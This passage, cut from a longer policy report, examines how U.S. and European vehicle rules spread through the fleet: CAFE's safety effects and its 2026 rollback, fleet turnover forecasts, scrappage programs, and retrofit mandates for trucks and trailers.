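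In the best-known estimate, *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Automobile Safety* (1989), the economists Robert Crandall and John Graham calculated that CAFE had made 1989 cars about 500 pounds lighter than they would otherwise have been, and that this would cause 2,200 to 3,900 extra deaths over the following ten years. In 2002 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the downsizing of the late 1970s and early 1980s had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 deaths in 1993 alone. Two members dissented because they thought the evidence was too weak to support a number. The committee also attributed only some of the downsizing to CAFE, since high gasoline prices would have led people to buy smaller cars anyway.

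These estimates mostly treated weight as protection, but a heavy car protects its own occupants partly by increasing the danger to the people it hits. Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer found in *Pounds That Kill* (2014) that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 47 percent. If the two cars in the head-on crash both lost a quarter of their weight, the crash would still change their speeds by the same amounts. So in crashes between vehicles, differences in weight matter more than average weight.

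Later studies examined how CAFE changed the whole distribution of vehicle weights. Mark Jacobsen estimated in 2013 that each additional mile per gallon would cause 149 more deaths a year under separate standards for cars and trucks, but would have almost no effect on safety under a single standard. Separate standards encourage people to switch from large cars to trucks, which are more dangerous to others. In 2017 Antonio Bento, Kevin Gillingham and Kevin Roth found that CAFE had made vehicle weights more unequal but lowered their average, and that the lower average prevented more deaths than the inequality caused.

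The later work is more convincing because it counts the people in both vehicles. It doesn't show that the early standards were harmless to everyone, and NHTSA still says they raised the risk for people in smaller vehicles. The agency says footprint targets have improved safety somewhat, because a carmaker can no longer comply just by shrinking its cars. Carmakers can still use lighter materials, which improve safety most when used in the heaviest trucks.

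### The 2025 law and the 2026 rule

In July 2025, Congress cut the fine for missing a CAFE standard to zero as part of a large budget law. The standards themselves remained in force, and at the time they were due to rise to a projected average of 50.4 mpg in model year 2031.

NHTSA then lowered the standards themselves. It had already declared in a June interpretive rule (NHTSA, 2025) that the law forbids it to consider electric cars or credit trading when it sets a standard. The statute does contain such a prohibition, but earlier administrations had read it more narrowly and included electric cars already on sale in the starting point for their calculations. This raised the standard for every carmaker, because an electric car counts as extremely efficient.

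NHTSA's administrator signed the final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), on September 25, 2026. It covers model years 2022 to 2031 and takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. NHTSA now projects an average of 34.9 mpg in model year 2031. The rule will mainly affect vehicles from model year 2028 on, because makers have already built most of the earlier ones, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). The rule also ends credit trading between makers.

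The government's main argument is affordability. The US Department of Transportation's *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize "Freedom Means Affordable Cars" Initiative* estimates that the rule will cut the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300 and save Americans $138 billion over five years. It also predicts 1,900 fewer deaths, on the theory that people keep old cars longer when new ones are more expensive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which had sued over the automatic braking standard, welcomed the change and said the previous standards had "effectively required a switchover to electric vehicles".

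Critics point out that drivers will spend more on gasoline, an average of $1,600 more according to NHTSA's own analysis, which the Environmental Defense Fund cited to Roll Call. On these figures the typical vehicle costs its owners more over its life, but they pay the extra cost gradually, and a buyer with an expensive car loan may still prefer the lower price. Much of the extra cost will also fall on people who buy the vehicle used and had no say in its design. Gasoline was close to $4.50 a gallon when the rule came out, and the fund said the extra cost would exceed $1,600 at such prices.

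The price cut is uncertain too. Susan Helper, an economist at Case Western Reserve University, told NPR (*The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars*, 2026) that new cars have become expensive mostly for other reasons, including their size, tariffs and extras such as infotainment systems. She also expects American carmakers to become less competitive abroad because they will get less practice building efficient cars. According to a Consumer Reports analysis cited by NPR, vehicles became about 30 percent more efficient between model years 2003 and 2021, while prices rose because the industry moved to expensive SUVs.

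Some of the numbers in this dispute seem to conflict because they use different baselines. The department expects the country to use 1.3 billion fewer barrels of oil in 2050 under the rule, but it is comparing 2050 with 2024, as St. John (2026) explains in *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules*. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026) says the rule itself will increase fuel use by 121 billion gallons through 2050, a figure that comes from NHTSA. Only the second figure measures the rule's effect, because oil use would also fall by 2050 under the old standards.

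The two sides also disagree about whether the old standards amounted to an electric-car mandate. Legally they did not, because a maker could comply in any way it liked. But few makers with a full range of trucks could have averaged 50.4 mpg without selling many electric or hybrid vehicles, or buying credits from a company that did. A strict enough performance standard can leave makers few practical ways to comply, even when the law lets them use any technology.

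### Why a schedule is easier to reverse than an airbag rule

NHTSA has changed the direction of CAFE with each recent change of administration. The table shows the yearly increases it required.

| Rule issued | Model years | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 2021–2026 | 1.5% |
| May 2022 | 2024–2026 | 8%, then 10% for 2026 |
| June 2024 | 2027–2031 | 2% for cars |
| September 2026 | 2022–2031 | Up to 1% |

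The airbag requirement also changed repeatedly for years, but it eventually became stable, while CAFE has not. One reason is that the 1991 act requires airbags by name, while the CAFE statute requires NHTSA only to set the "maximum feasible" average, which leaves each administration to judge what is feasible. The CAFE statute also limits each rule to five model years, so NHTSA must keep issuing new ones. NHTSA must issue a rule that tightens a standard at least 18 months before the model year begins, but it can loosen one without that notice.

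CAFE was even more vulnerable because it was enforced through fines. Congress set the fines to zero in a budget law, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. That procedure can be used to change what people owe the government, but using it to repeal a crash test would be much harder.

Few makers would have dropped airbags after a repeal, because buyers wanted them, but demand for efficient cars rises and falls with the price of gasoline. A maker can also lower its average fuel economy without redesigning anything, by selling more of its large models.

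The Supreme Court's 1983 airbag decision still helps opponents of the new rule, because it requires NHTSA to explain a weaker standard as carefully as a stricter one. On October 2, 2026, a coalition of 26 states, counties and cities sued, as did five environmental and consumer groups. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit challenging Trump Administration’s illegal rollback* (2026) argues that the agency's "novel reinterpretation" of the law makes the program ineffective. Since 2024, federal courts have had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to the agency. If they agree with NHTSA's reading of the law on electric cars, that reading will also bind later administrations, and one that wants much higher standards may need a new law.

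### Rules that set a share of sales

Some governments combine features of an equipment rule and a fleet average by requiring that a share of each maker's sales use a particular technology. California's zero-emission vehicle rule is the best-known example. In 1990 the state ordered large carmakers to make 2 percent of their sales there emission-free by 1998 and 10 percent by 2003. Battery cars were still expensive and had a short range, and in 1996 the state dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. A later version required 35 percent in model year 2026 and 100 percent by 2035.

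California could do this because it was regulating air pollution, not safety. The Clean Air Act lets it ask EPA for a waiver to set its own emission standards, and other states may copy them. In 2025 Congress revoked the waiver that allowed the 100 percent rule. California and other states sued, arguing that Congress had used a procedure that did not apply to waivers.

Carmakers could trade credits under the California rule, and a single car could earn more than one. Under the version for model years 2018 to 2025, a long-range electric car could earn up to four credits. The state therefore expected that, with a 22 percent requirement in 2025, only about 8 percent of cars sold would be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid. The 1984 airbag rule had also given some cars extra credit, counting each as one and a half.

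NHTSA still phases in safety equipment by applying new requirements to a growing share of each maker's vehicles. Under its rule on event data recorders, which store information about a crash, the recorders must meet a new standard in 25 percent of a maker's vehicles from September 2028, then in 50 and 75 percent, and in all of them from September 2031 (Federal Register, 2026). Unlike CAFE's averaging, this flexibility ends once every vehicle must comply.

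### Could a fleet average work for safety?

A permanent average requires a quantity that regulators can measure for each model and add up across a fleet. Fuel consumption suits this well because a laboratory can test a car before anyone buys it, and the gallons one car saves offset the gallons another wastes.

The closest equivalent for safety would be the number of deaths or serious injuries a model causes per billion miles, which no laboratory can measure. Crash tests record forces on dummies in a few kinds of crash, and star ratings turn those readings into grades that can't be meaningfully averaged. A five-star car and a one-star car are not equivalent to two three-star cars. Records of real crashes come closer, but they take years to accumulate, and they reflect who drives the car as well as how safe it is. A minivan may have a better record than a sports car mainly because parents drive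 it carefully.

Even with a perfect measure, averaging would be unfair to some buyers. Suppose the standard were an average of 10 occupant deaths per billion miles, and a maker sold equal numbers of an expensive model with a rate of 5 and a cheap one with a rate of 15, both driven the same distance. The maker would comply, but buyers of the cheap model would face three times the risk. A permanent average would also let makers leave new safety equipment out of their cheap models indefinitely.

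This objection is weaker when the equipment protects people outside the car. A pedestrian could be hit by any car nearby, so the risk depends on all of them. A regulator could measure how much each model's automatic braking reduces the speed at which it hits a test mannequin, by day and at night, and require a minimum average across a maker's sales. Makers could then improve the models where it was cheapest to do so. But a heavy pickup is more likely to kill than a small car at the same speed, so a good result in the small car wouldn't fully make up for a bad one in the pickup. The regulator would therefore have to convert impact speeds into expected deaths.

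Regulators could apply either kind of rule to automated driving. They could require automated vehicles to make up a certain share of sales, which would need only a clear definition of which vehicles count. Or they could set a standard for the average crash rate, which would need records of crashes and miles from every maker, adjusted for where and when the cars drove. Without that adjustment, the standard would favor companies that chose the easiest roads, such as one running robotaxis at 25 mph on dry city streets over one running trucks on icy highways.

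## How long does a rule for new cars take to change the traffic?

Equipment rules and fleet averages both change traffic only as owners scrap old cars and buy new ones. In the United States, a device that every new car has today will take more than 20 years to reach nearly every car on the road.

### The arithmetic of turnover

Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and have about 290 million on the road, so new vehicles make up roughly 5.5 percent of the fleet each year. If the fleet stays the same size and every new car has a certain device from now on, how fast the device spreads depends on which cars owners scrap.

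If owners always scrap the oldest cars first, each year's new cars replace 5.5 percent of the fleet, and none of the scrapped cars has the device. The share of cars with the device therefore rises by 5.5 percentage points a year and reaches 95 percent after 0.95 / 0.055 = 17.3 years.

If owners are equally likely to scrap a car of any age, a growing number of the cars scrapped each year already have the device. The share of cars without it after *t* years is e^(−0.055*t*), which falls to 5 percent when *t* = ln 20 / 0.055, or about 54 years.

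| Share of cars with the device | Years if the oldest go first | Years if scrapping is random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 13 |
| 80% | 15 | 29 |
| 95% | 17 | 54 |

Real fleets lie between these extremes. Old cars are more likely to need a repair that isn't worth the money, but crashes also destroy new cars, and some people keep a car for 30 years. Average age gives a rough idea of where the American fleet falls. It would be about 9 years if the oldest cars were always scrapped first and 18 if scrapping were random. The actual average is 12.8 years, according to the National Safety Council. The oldest cars also disappear much faster than they would under random scrapping, which would leave 11 percent of a model year's cars in use after 40 years. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for the new fuel-economy rule, reports that fewer than 2 percent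 typically remain in use after that time.

Turnover is also slowing. The average age of cars on the road has risen by about 10 percent in ten years, from roughly 11.6 years. Longer-lasting cars are good for their owners, but they delay the spread of new technology.

The same rule can therefore work at different speeds in different places. Cars in the European Union are about as old on average as American ones, but national averages range from around 8 years in Luxembourg to more than 17 in Greece. Equipment the EU requires on new cars will therefore take much longer to become common in Greece than in Luxembourg. In China, new vehicles make up around 7 percent of the fleet each year and the fleet is still growing, so new equipment spreads faster.

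Counting cars somewhat understates how fast traffic changes, because people drive newer cars more. If half of all cars have a device and travel 13,000 miles a year each, while the other half travel 8,000, the cars with the device account for 62 percent of the miles. But the remaining old cars are the most dangerous to be in. In a 2013 research note on fatal crashes, NHTSA found that drivers of vehicles at least 18 years old were 71 percent more likely to die than drivers of vehicles up to three years old.

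### Forecasts for American cars

The best-known forecasts of how safety features will spread are in the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2015) and its later updates. The institute, a sister organization of IIHS, studies insurance claims.

It starts with a list of which features were standard or optional on each model in each year, and matches the list to registration records. To project the fleet forward, it uses the previous 30 years to estimate how many new vehicles people will register and what share of vehicles will disappear at each age. A statistical model then predicts how common each feature will be among cars of each model year.

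Every new car has had to have stability control since September 2011, and in 2014 it was available on 47 percent of registered vehicles. In 2015 the institute forecast that this would reach 95 percent in 2032. It forecast that front crash prevention, which warns of a collision ahead or brakes automatically, would reach 95 percent in 2045. The institute calculated that if the government required front crash prevention on all 2016 models, it would reach that level only six years sooner.

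That six-year gain makes a mandate look less useful than it is. Suppose that without a mandate, the share of new cars with a device would rise steadily from zero to 100 percent over ten years. A mandate at the start would put the device in about 80 million more cars, half of the ten years' production. Those cars would protect people for years before 95 percent of the fleet had the device.

The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) moved the date for stability control from 2032 to 2034. The institute lowered its assumption for annual growth in new registrations from 2 percent in 2015 to 0.7 percent by 2024, which probably explains much of the delay. The table shows its 2024 forecasts.

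| Feature | On all or nearly all new cars from | Share of registered vehicles, 2023 | Forecast to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | September 2011 | 80% (available) | 2034 |
| Rear cameras | May 2018 | 57% | 2040 |
| Automatic emergency braking | About September 2022 | 28% | 2045 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centering | No date set | 5% | After 2050 |

For the first three features, the wait is 22 or 23 years after nearly all new cars had them. If cars that meet the stricter braking requirements of Standard No. 127 spread at the same rate, they will make up 95 percent of the fleet in the early 2050s. NHTSA's proposed delay would push that date back by up to two years, depending on how many makers comply early.

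In May 2025, the institute expected 55 percent of registered vehicles to have automatic emergency braking by 2029 and 78 percent to have rear cameras, according to the National Safety Council. The outlook had hardly changed from a year earlier, when it forecast 51 and 76 percent for 2028.

These forecasts are most reliable for the next few years. No feature has reached every car, so the institute has not observed how a feature spreads through the last few percent. It also found that cars with stability control or good crash-avoidance systems stay on the road longer than similar cars without them, but it left this out of the forecasts.

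Even large benefits for individual cars can take a long time to show up in national statistics. A 2023 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety modeled the spread of driver-assistance features and estimated that they would prevent about 249,400 deaths from 2021 through 2050 (range 152,100 to 298,300). But the National Safety Council notes that annual deaths stay roughly level in the study's projections.

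### Available and fitted

How common a feature is depends on whether you count new models or all registered vehicles. In 2015, automatic emergency braking was standard or optional on 39 percent of new model lines, but on only about 4 percent of registered vehicles. Most cars on the road were older, and the models that offered it were often luxury cars with low sales.

Even the lower figure overstates how many cars had the feature, because many buyers don't pay for an option. The institute counts a feature as "available" on a car if the model offered it, whether as standard or as an option. In 2023, automatic emergency braking was standard on 20.6 percent of registered vehicles and optional on another 15.7 percent, so it was available on 36.3 percent. The institute estimated that only 27.5 percent had it, so fewer than half of the buyers who were offered the option took it.

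The institute estimated those rates from identification numbers that 13 manufacturers supplied, and filled the gaps for other makers using their cars' model year, size, class and price. Counting only cars fitted with a feature, rather than all cars on which it was available, gives a date one to five years later for the feature reaching half the fleet. The institute had no such data for stability control, so its dates for that feature are still based on availability. This will matter little by 2034, because stability control has been standard on nearly all new cars for more than a decade.

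Without a rule, far fewer vehicles can have a feature than were available with it. In 2023, adaptive cruise control with lane centering, which no rule requires, was available on 12 percent of registered vehicles and fitted on 5 percent. Once a rule makes a feature compulsory, this difference disappears on new cars.

### Why a stricter rule can keep old cars running

In a 1982 paper, *Differentiated Regulation*, the economist Howard Gruenspecht argued that a rule for new cars also affects how long people keep old ones, an effect left out of the arithmetic so far. If a stricter standard makes new cars more expensive, some people buy a used car instead or keep the one they have. The price of used cars rises, and repairing an old car becomes more worthwhile.

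Suppose an old car needs a $2,800 repair, after which it would be worth $3,000, and a scrapyard will pay $400 for it unrepaired. The owner would gain only $200 by repairing it, so the owner scraps it. If used-car prices rise by 10 percent, the repaired car is worth $3,300, the gain is $500, and the owner repairs it.

Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect. Gruenspecht simulated the tighter emission limits for 1981 cars and found that they could raise total emissions of some pollutants for several years, because old cars polluted so much more than new ones. In the long run, the old cars wear out and the stricter limits reduce pollution.

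*Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), by the Harvard economist Robert Stavins, examines the wider group of rules whose strictness depends on when a car, factory or power station was built. He attributes their popularity both to the lower cost of equipping new things and to politics, since existing owners lobby harder than people who haven't bought anything yet. But such rules also give existing owners a reason to put off replacement. A 1993 study of American electric utilities by Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue found that these rules had raised the average age of generating equipment by about three years but had no statistically significant effect on total emissions.

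Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem measured the effect for cars in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015). They couldn't simply compare used-car prices with scrappage, because each affects the other. If owners scrap many cars of one model, for example, the rest become scarce and their price rises. So they used changes in gasoline prices, which affect the value of some used cars more than others. When gasoline becomes more expensive, an old pickup loses value compared with an old compact. Using American registrations and used-car prices, they found that a $1 change in the price of a gallon changed the number of efficient cars scrapped, relative to inefficient ones, by 18 percent.

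From this they estimated that a 1 percent rise in a used car's value reduces scrappage by about 0.7 percent. If owners normally scrap 10 percent of cars of a certain age each year, a 10 percent rise in value would lower that share to 9.3 percent. They put this figure into a model of fuel-economy standards and found that the Gruenspecht effect, in which people keep old cars longer, eliminated 13 to 16 percent of the expected fuel savings.

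For most safety equipment the effect should be much smaller, because the equipment is cheap compared with a car. NHTSA assumes that a 1 percent rise in the price of new cars reduces sales by 0.4 percent. The $22 cost of Standard No. 127 is about 0.04 percent of a typical new-car price of $50,000. Sales would fall by fewer than 3,000 vehicles a year out of 16 million, even if no buyer valued the better braking.

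Airbags cost much more. At NHTSA's 1984 estimate of $320 for the front seats, they would have added about 3 percent to the price of an average new car and cut sales by a little over 1 percent. But in the version of the model where the oldest cars leave the road first, even a permanent 1 percent drop in sales would delay the 95 percent mark by only two months. Recessions and shortages can matter far more. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, new registrations fell by 22 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

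Critics of safety rules can still object to their combined cost. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that some members of Congress say advanced safety technology is driving up the price of new vehicles. Twenty devices at $200 each would raise the price by $4,000 and, by NHTSA's figure, cut sales by about 3 percent. That would be a reason to check that each device is worth its cost. The 3 percent figure would overstate the drop in sales if buyers wanted the equipment, as they did with airbags by the 1990s.

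### The safety claim for the 2026 fuel-economy rule

The government used the Gruenspecht effect to support its prediction that the 2026 fuel-economy rule would lead to 1,900 fewer deaths. The US Department of Transportation also says the rule will prevent more than 300,000 serious injuries, and it attributes both benefits to "encouraging new car sales". When NHTSA proposed the rule in December 2025, it estimated that the rule would save more than 1,500 lives through 2050.

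By this reasoning, makers spend less on fuel-saving technology and pass all the savings on to buyers. Cheaper new cars sell better, used cars lose value, and owners scrap old cars sooner. More of the country's driving then takes place in newer cars, which protect people better.

Each step is plausible, but the effect on the fleet is small. NHTSA's model assumes that buyers weigh the price cut against the first three years of fuel costs. Suppose they expect to spend $400 more on gasoline over those years, so the predicted $1,300 cut is worth $900 to them. That is 1.8 percent of the price of a $50,000 vehicle, which would raise sales by about 0.7 percent, or 115,000 vehicles a year in a fleet of 290 million.

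The result also depends heavily on how many years of fuel costs buyers consider. If they counted all $1,600 of extra gasoline over the vehicle's life, new cars would seem $300 more expensive and sales would fall slightly. NHTSA's three-year assumption is defensible, since economists disagree about how much buyers value future fuel savings, but the safety benefit from extra sales depends on an assumption like it. The benefit also shrinks if carmakers keep part of their cost savings as profit.

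In NHTSA's model, deaths fall partly because people drive newer cars and partly because cars that use more fuel make each mile more expensive, so people drive less and have fewer crashes. NHTSA includes both effects in its safety estimates, but the department's announcement attributes all 1,900 lives saved to new-car sales. The deaths avoided because people can afford fewer trips are a real safety gain, but they don't result from people moving into safer cars.

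In 2018 the government proposed freezing fuel-economy standards and predicted that this would prevent about 12,700 deaths. Antonio Bento and ten other economists, including Jacobsen and van Benthem, criticized the analysis in *Science* that December. A freeze would make new cars cheaper, which should make the fleet slightly larger because cars in general become more affordable. But the government's model predicted 6 million fewer vehicles in 2029 than under the existing standards. Fewer vehicles meant less driving and fewer deaths, so much of the predicted safety benefit came from this implausible decrease in the fleet. By the final rule in 2020, the estimate of deaths prevented had fallen to about 3,300.

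NHTSA has since corrected part of this. It now assumes in its model that people's basic travel needs stay the same whatever the standard is, so a change in the number of vehicles can't by itself eliminate trips. The agency also expects cheaper cars from model year 2032 onward to reduce the use of older 2027 to 2030 models by only an "extremely small" amount, though the oldest cars matter more for safety.

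Even if the estimate of 1,900 lives saved is right, it is small compared with the estimated 36,640 road deaths that Axios reports for the United States in 2025. Spread over the years to 2050, as in the proposal, the 1,900 lives come to about 75 a year, or 0.2 percent of the 2025 deaths. The department's proposed delay to Standard No. 127 could lead to about 720 more deaths, which is more than a third of the number of lives the department expects cheaper cars to save.

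### Paying owners to scrap old cars

A government can counter the Gruenspecht effect by paying people to scrap their cars. In the example of the $2,800 repair, an owner offered $1,000 to scrap the old car would accept even after used-car prices had risen.

In the summer of 2009, the US Car Allowance Rebate System, better known as Cash for Clunkers, gave people $3,500 or $4,500 toward a more efficient new vehicle if they traded in a working one that got 18 miles per gallon or less. Dealers had to destroy the old engine. The program cost about $2.85 billion and removed about 680,000 vehicles from the road, roughly the number of new vehicles Americans now buy in two weeks.

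Much of the money went to people who would have bought a new car soon anyway. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi compared American cities that had many eligible vehicles with cities that had few. They estimated that the program added 370,000 purchases in July and August 2009, and that sales then fell by nearly as much over the next seven months. Mark Hoekstra, Steven Puller and Jeremy West compared households whose old cars just met the 18-mpg limit with households whose cars just missed it, and also found that the extra sales disappeared within months. Because the rules favored efficient models, people also bought cheaper cars than they would have otherwise, which reduced carmakers' revenue by about $5 billion.

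These results are worse for the program as economic stimulus than as a way to renew the fleet. A dealer who destroys an engine takes that car off the road for good, even if its owner would otherwise have bought a new car a few months later and sold the old one. The benefit depends on how long the old car would have lasted. Owners are most willing to hand over cars that are nearly worthless, and Ryan Sandler found signs of this in a 2012 study of a buyback program in the San Francisco Bay Area. Requiring that cars still run excludes only the worst of them.

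Germany ran a larger program the same year. It paid €2,500 to people who scrapped a car at least nine years old and bought a new or nearly new one. The program cost €5 billion and replaced almost 2 million cars, close to 5 percent of the country's total. When the International Transport Forum reviewed the German, French and American programs in 2011, it estimated that each would prevent only dozens of deaths. China subsidized the scrapping of about 2.9 million vehicles in 2024, but its fleet is much bigger than Germany's.

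Scrapping enough cars to substantially change American traffic would be expensive. At the average Cash for Clunkers payment of about $4,200, removing the oldest fifth of the fleet, or 58 million vehicles, would cost about $240 billion. It would also destroy many of the cheapest used cars, so people who can't afford a new car even with the payment would have to pay more for the remaining used ones. A smaller program could pay low-income owners to replace a very old car with a newer used one that has stability control and side airbags. This would cost less per car and help the people most exposed to the danger.

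## When must owners of existing cars add equipment?

Adding equipment to an old vehicle can cost far less than paying its owner to scrap it, if a mechanic can fit the equipment without rebuilding the vehicle. Governments have mostly required such retrofits of companies that run trucks, buses and trailers. Private owners usually only have to maintain the equipment their cars came with, unless they want to drive in certain cities or a court has convicted them of dangerous driving.

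### The 1999 power over commercial vehicles

In December 1999 Congress explicitly authorized the Secretary of Transportation to set safety standards for commercial vehicles "subsequent to initial manufacture". According to NHTSA's *Addition to Related Uncodified Provisions of the Motor Vehicle Safety Statute*, the department has NHTSA write the retrofit standards that closely follow a standard for new vehicles, while FMCSA, which regulates trucking and bus companies, writes all others.

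NHTSA appears never to have completed a retrofit standard under this power. It considered requiring seat belts on existing intercity buses, and in 2010 it estimated that adding them would cost about $6,000 per bus, or up to $34,000 if the bus's structure needed reinforcement. In 2013 it required lap and shoulder belts on new buses only.

### Reflective tape on old trailers

The clearest American example of a retrofit order slightly predates the 1999 power. At night, drivers often failed to see a truck's trailer until they were too close to stop, so NHTSA required red-and-white reflective tape or reflectors on the sides and rear of heavy trailers built from December 1993. In 1998 Congress ordered a rule for older trailers too. It told the department to consider cost-effectiveness and how much trucking companies had already done voluntarily, according to the Federal Register (2001).

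The Federal Highway Administration, which regulated trucking before FMCSA existed, issued the rule in March 1999 and gave companies until June 2001 to comply. Transport Topics' *Trailer Tape Retrofit Approved* reported that the agency had never made truckers bring old vehicles up to a new-vehicle standard. The industry's main lobby, the American Trucking Associations, did not oppose the rule but asked for more time and flexibility.

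GAO's *Federal Highway Administration* (1999) gives the official estimates for the rule, which covered 815,000 trailers. Tape and labor would cost $126 to $174 per trailer, and taking a trailer out of service would cost another $140. The total was $228 million, or about $280 a trailer. Transport Topics' *Reflective Tape Retrofit Goes Ahead* reports that trucking officials put the total closer to $1 billion, which would be about $1,200 a trailer. The government expected the retrofit to prevent 102 deaths and 1,766 injuries before the old trailers wore out.

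Morgan (2001), in *The Effectiveness of Retroreflective Tape on Heavy Trailers*, analyzed 10,959 crashes investigated by police in Florida and Pennsylvania. She compared trailers with and without tape, and used crashes that tape could not affect, such as those involving only the truck, as a baseline. Tape reduced side and rear collisions in the dark by 29 percent, about twice the 15 percent the government had forecast. The reduction was 41 percent on unlit roads. Tape had no significant effect in daylight. Clean tape cut rear collisions in the dark by 53 percent, compared with 27 percent for dirty tape.

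Morgan estimated that tape would save 191 to 350 lives a year once every heavy trailer had it. NHTSA later estimated that tape saved 161 lives in 2012, a figure the tape manufacturer 3M cites. Most of this benefit comes from the rule for new trailers. The retrofit order accounts for only part of the benefit from tape on older trailers, because almost half of the older trailers in Morgan's study of crashes from 1997 to 1999 already had it.

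The vehicles covered by a retrofit rule eventually go out of use. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Retroreflective Sheeting on Semitrailers* (2025) proposed repealing the reflective tape requirement for trailers built before December 1993 because hardly any are still in use. Overdrive's *FMCSA finalizes removal, amendment of 12 of 18 ‘burdensome’ regs previously identified* lists the 12 rule changes that FMCSA completed in February 2026, and the repeal is not among them.

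### Mirrors on European trucks

A truck driver turning across a bicycle lane may be unable to see a cyclist beside the cab. The European Commission attributed about 400 deaths a year to trucks' blind spots. The European Union required better mirrors on all new trucks from January 2007, but the Commission calculated that replacing the whole fleet would take at least 16 years. The EU therefore ordered owners of trucks over 3.5 tonnes, first registered from 2000 onward, to fit wide-angle and close-range mirrors on the passenger side by March 31, 2009.

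The EU order to retrofit blind-spot mirrors covered about 3.7 million trucks, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2012). Commercial Motor's *EU makes ruling on retrofit blind-spot mirrors for LGVs* reported that officials expected the order to cost €100 to €150 per truck and save more than 1,200 lives by 2020. If a standard mirror did not fit, the owner could use another device, such as a camera and screen.

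Trucks already had to pass an annual inspection that included mirrors, so governments did not need a new enforcement system. But most governments could not say how many trucks failed because of the directive, since inspectors did not record violations of the new requirement separately from ordinary mirror damage. Cyprus, Luxembourg and Poland wrote the directive into national law only after the deadline for fitting the mirrors.

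Deaths of cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians in crashes with trucks fell by 27.5 percent between 2005 and 2009, more than the 21.5 percent the Commission had expected. But Knight (2011), in *A study of the implementation of Directive 2007/38/EC*, a review for the Commission, found good reasons to doubt that the mirrors were responsible. Cyclist deaths had already dropped sharply in 2006. Deaths in crashes with buses also fell faster than expected, although the EU had not ordered mirrors for existing buses. Where records identified the truck's maneuver, deaths involving a turn toward the passenger side, which the mirrors should prevent, fell only from 56 in 2001 to 51 in 2009.

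Knight had less than a year of data from after the deadline, so the mirrors may have done more good later. The original analysis assumed that they would prevent 40 percent of deaths in such turns, with benefits worth 4.1 times the cost. On those figures, preventing about 10 percent would be enough to cover the cost. But a mirror helps only if the driver looks in it at the right moment, and a truck driver making a turn has to check several mirrors and watch the road ahead. In one test that Knight describes, a cyclist at the edge of the next lane was invisible from the cab even with the required side mirrors and three extra devices.

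### London's permit for trucks

London instead made better visibility a condition of entering the city. Under its Direct Vision Standard, every truck over 12 tonnes has a rating from zero to five stars for how much the driver can see directly through the windows. Extra equipment cannot change this permanent rating but can make up for a low one, according to Transport for London's *Direct Vision Standard and HGV Safety Permit Scheme*. When Transport for London began enforcing the standard in March 2021, zero-star trucks needed a set of safety devices to get a permit.

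In October 2024 the authority raised the minimum to three stars. Trucks rated below that now need newer equipment, including sensors that detect people near the cab. The permit is free, but the equipment costs much more than a mirror. In 2011 Knight found a camera and recorder kit for about £640 before tax, and the current London package includes more than that kit did. Operators who needed more time had until May 4, 2025, after which they risked a £550 fine, according to Highways News' *London’s HGV drivers face £550 fine from Monday 5 May*.

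Compliance has been high. Transport for London's *TfL and London Councils progress plans to further improve lorry safety*, written before the 2024 change, reports that owners had fitted safety devices to more than 151,000 zero-star trucks and that over 94 percent of trucks on London's roads each day had a permit. Most of these trucks probably also work outside London, so other towns benefit from the equipment too.

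The results look good, though they come from the authority that runs the program. Transport for London's *Pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist deaths, and serious injuries in collisions with HGVs* (2025) reports a 50 percent fall, from an average of 71 deaths and serious injuries a year in 2017–2019 to 35 in 2024. The average for 2022–2024 was 44, a fall of 38 percent, which is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on one good year. Across all London traffic the fall was only 4.5 percent, so something specific to trucks probably improved. The added equipment may not be the only cause, because companies also bought newer trucks with better windows and the city stepped up enforcement. The stricter 2024 rules can explain little of the fall, because they had hardly begun.

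### The American plan for truck speed limiters

In 2016 NHTSA and FMCSA proposed that new trucks and buses over 26,000 pounds have a device limiting their top speed, and that operators keep it working. They estimated that a limit of 60 miles per hour would save 162 to 498 lives a year, and a limit of 68 would save 27 to 96. In 2022 FMCSA suggested extending the requirement to existing trucks whose engine computers could limit speed. Many trucks already had such a computer, and a technician would only have to change a setting. Slower trips would be a larger burden than this adjustment.

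The agencies withdrew the plan in July 2025, citing safety concerns and gaps in the data on costs and benefits. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small truckers, had long argued that trucks moving more slowly than the cars around them would cause crashes. That is plausible on American highways with limits of 75 or 80 miles per hour, and the benefit was uncertain, since official estimates of it varied widely. The dispute was also about competition. Many large companies already used speed limiters when the American Trucking Associations asked for them in 2006, so the rule would have slowed mainly their smaller rivals.

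In the 1990s, the European Union began requiring speed limiters on new heavy trucks and ordered owners to add them to those registered since 1988. It set the maximum speed at 90 kilometers (56 miles) per hour. London has gone further with its buses, which private companies run under contract to the city. Transport for London reports that about 35 percent of them have had safety equipment added, including a system that keeps the bus within the local speed limit.

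### Inspection of private cars

Inspections are the most common rule for private cars already in use. Britain's annual MOT (Ministry of Transport) test began in 1960 for cars at least ten years old and now generally applies from the third year. It requires owners to maintain the equipment a car has, but not to add any. A car fails if its airbag warning lamp shows a fault, but a car that never had airbags does not fail for lacking them.

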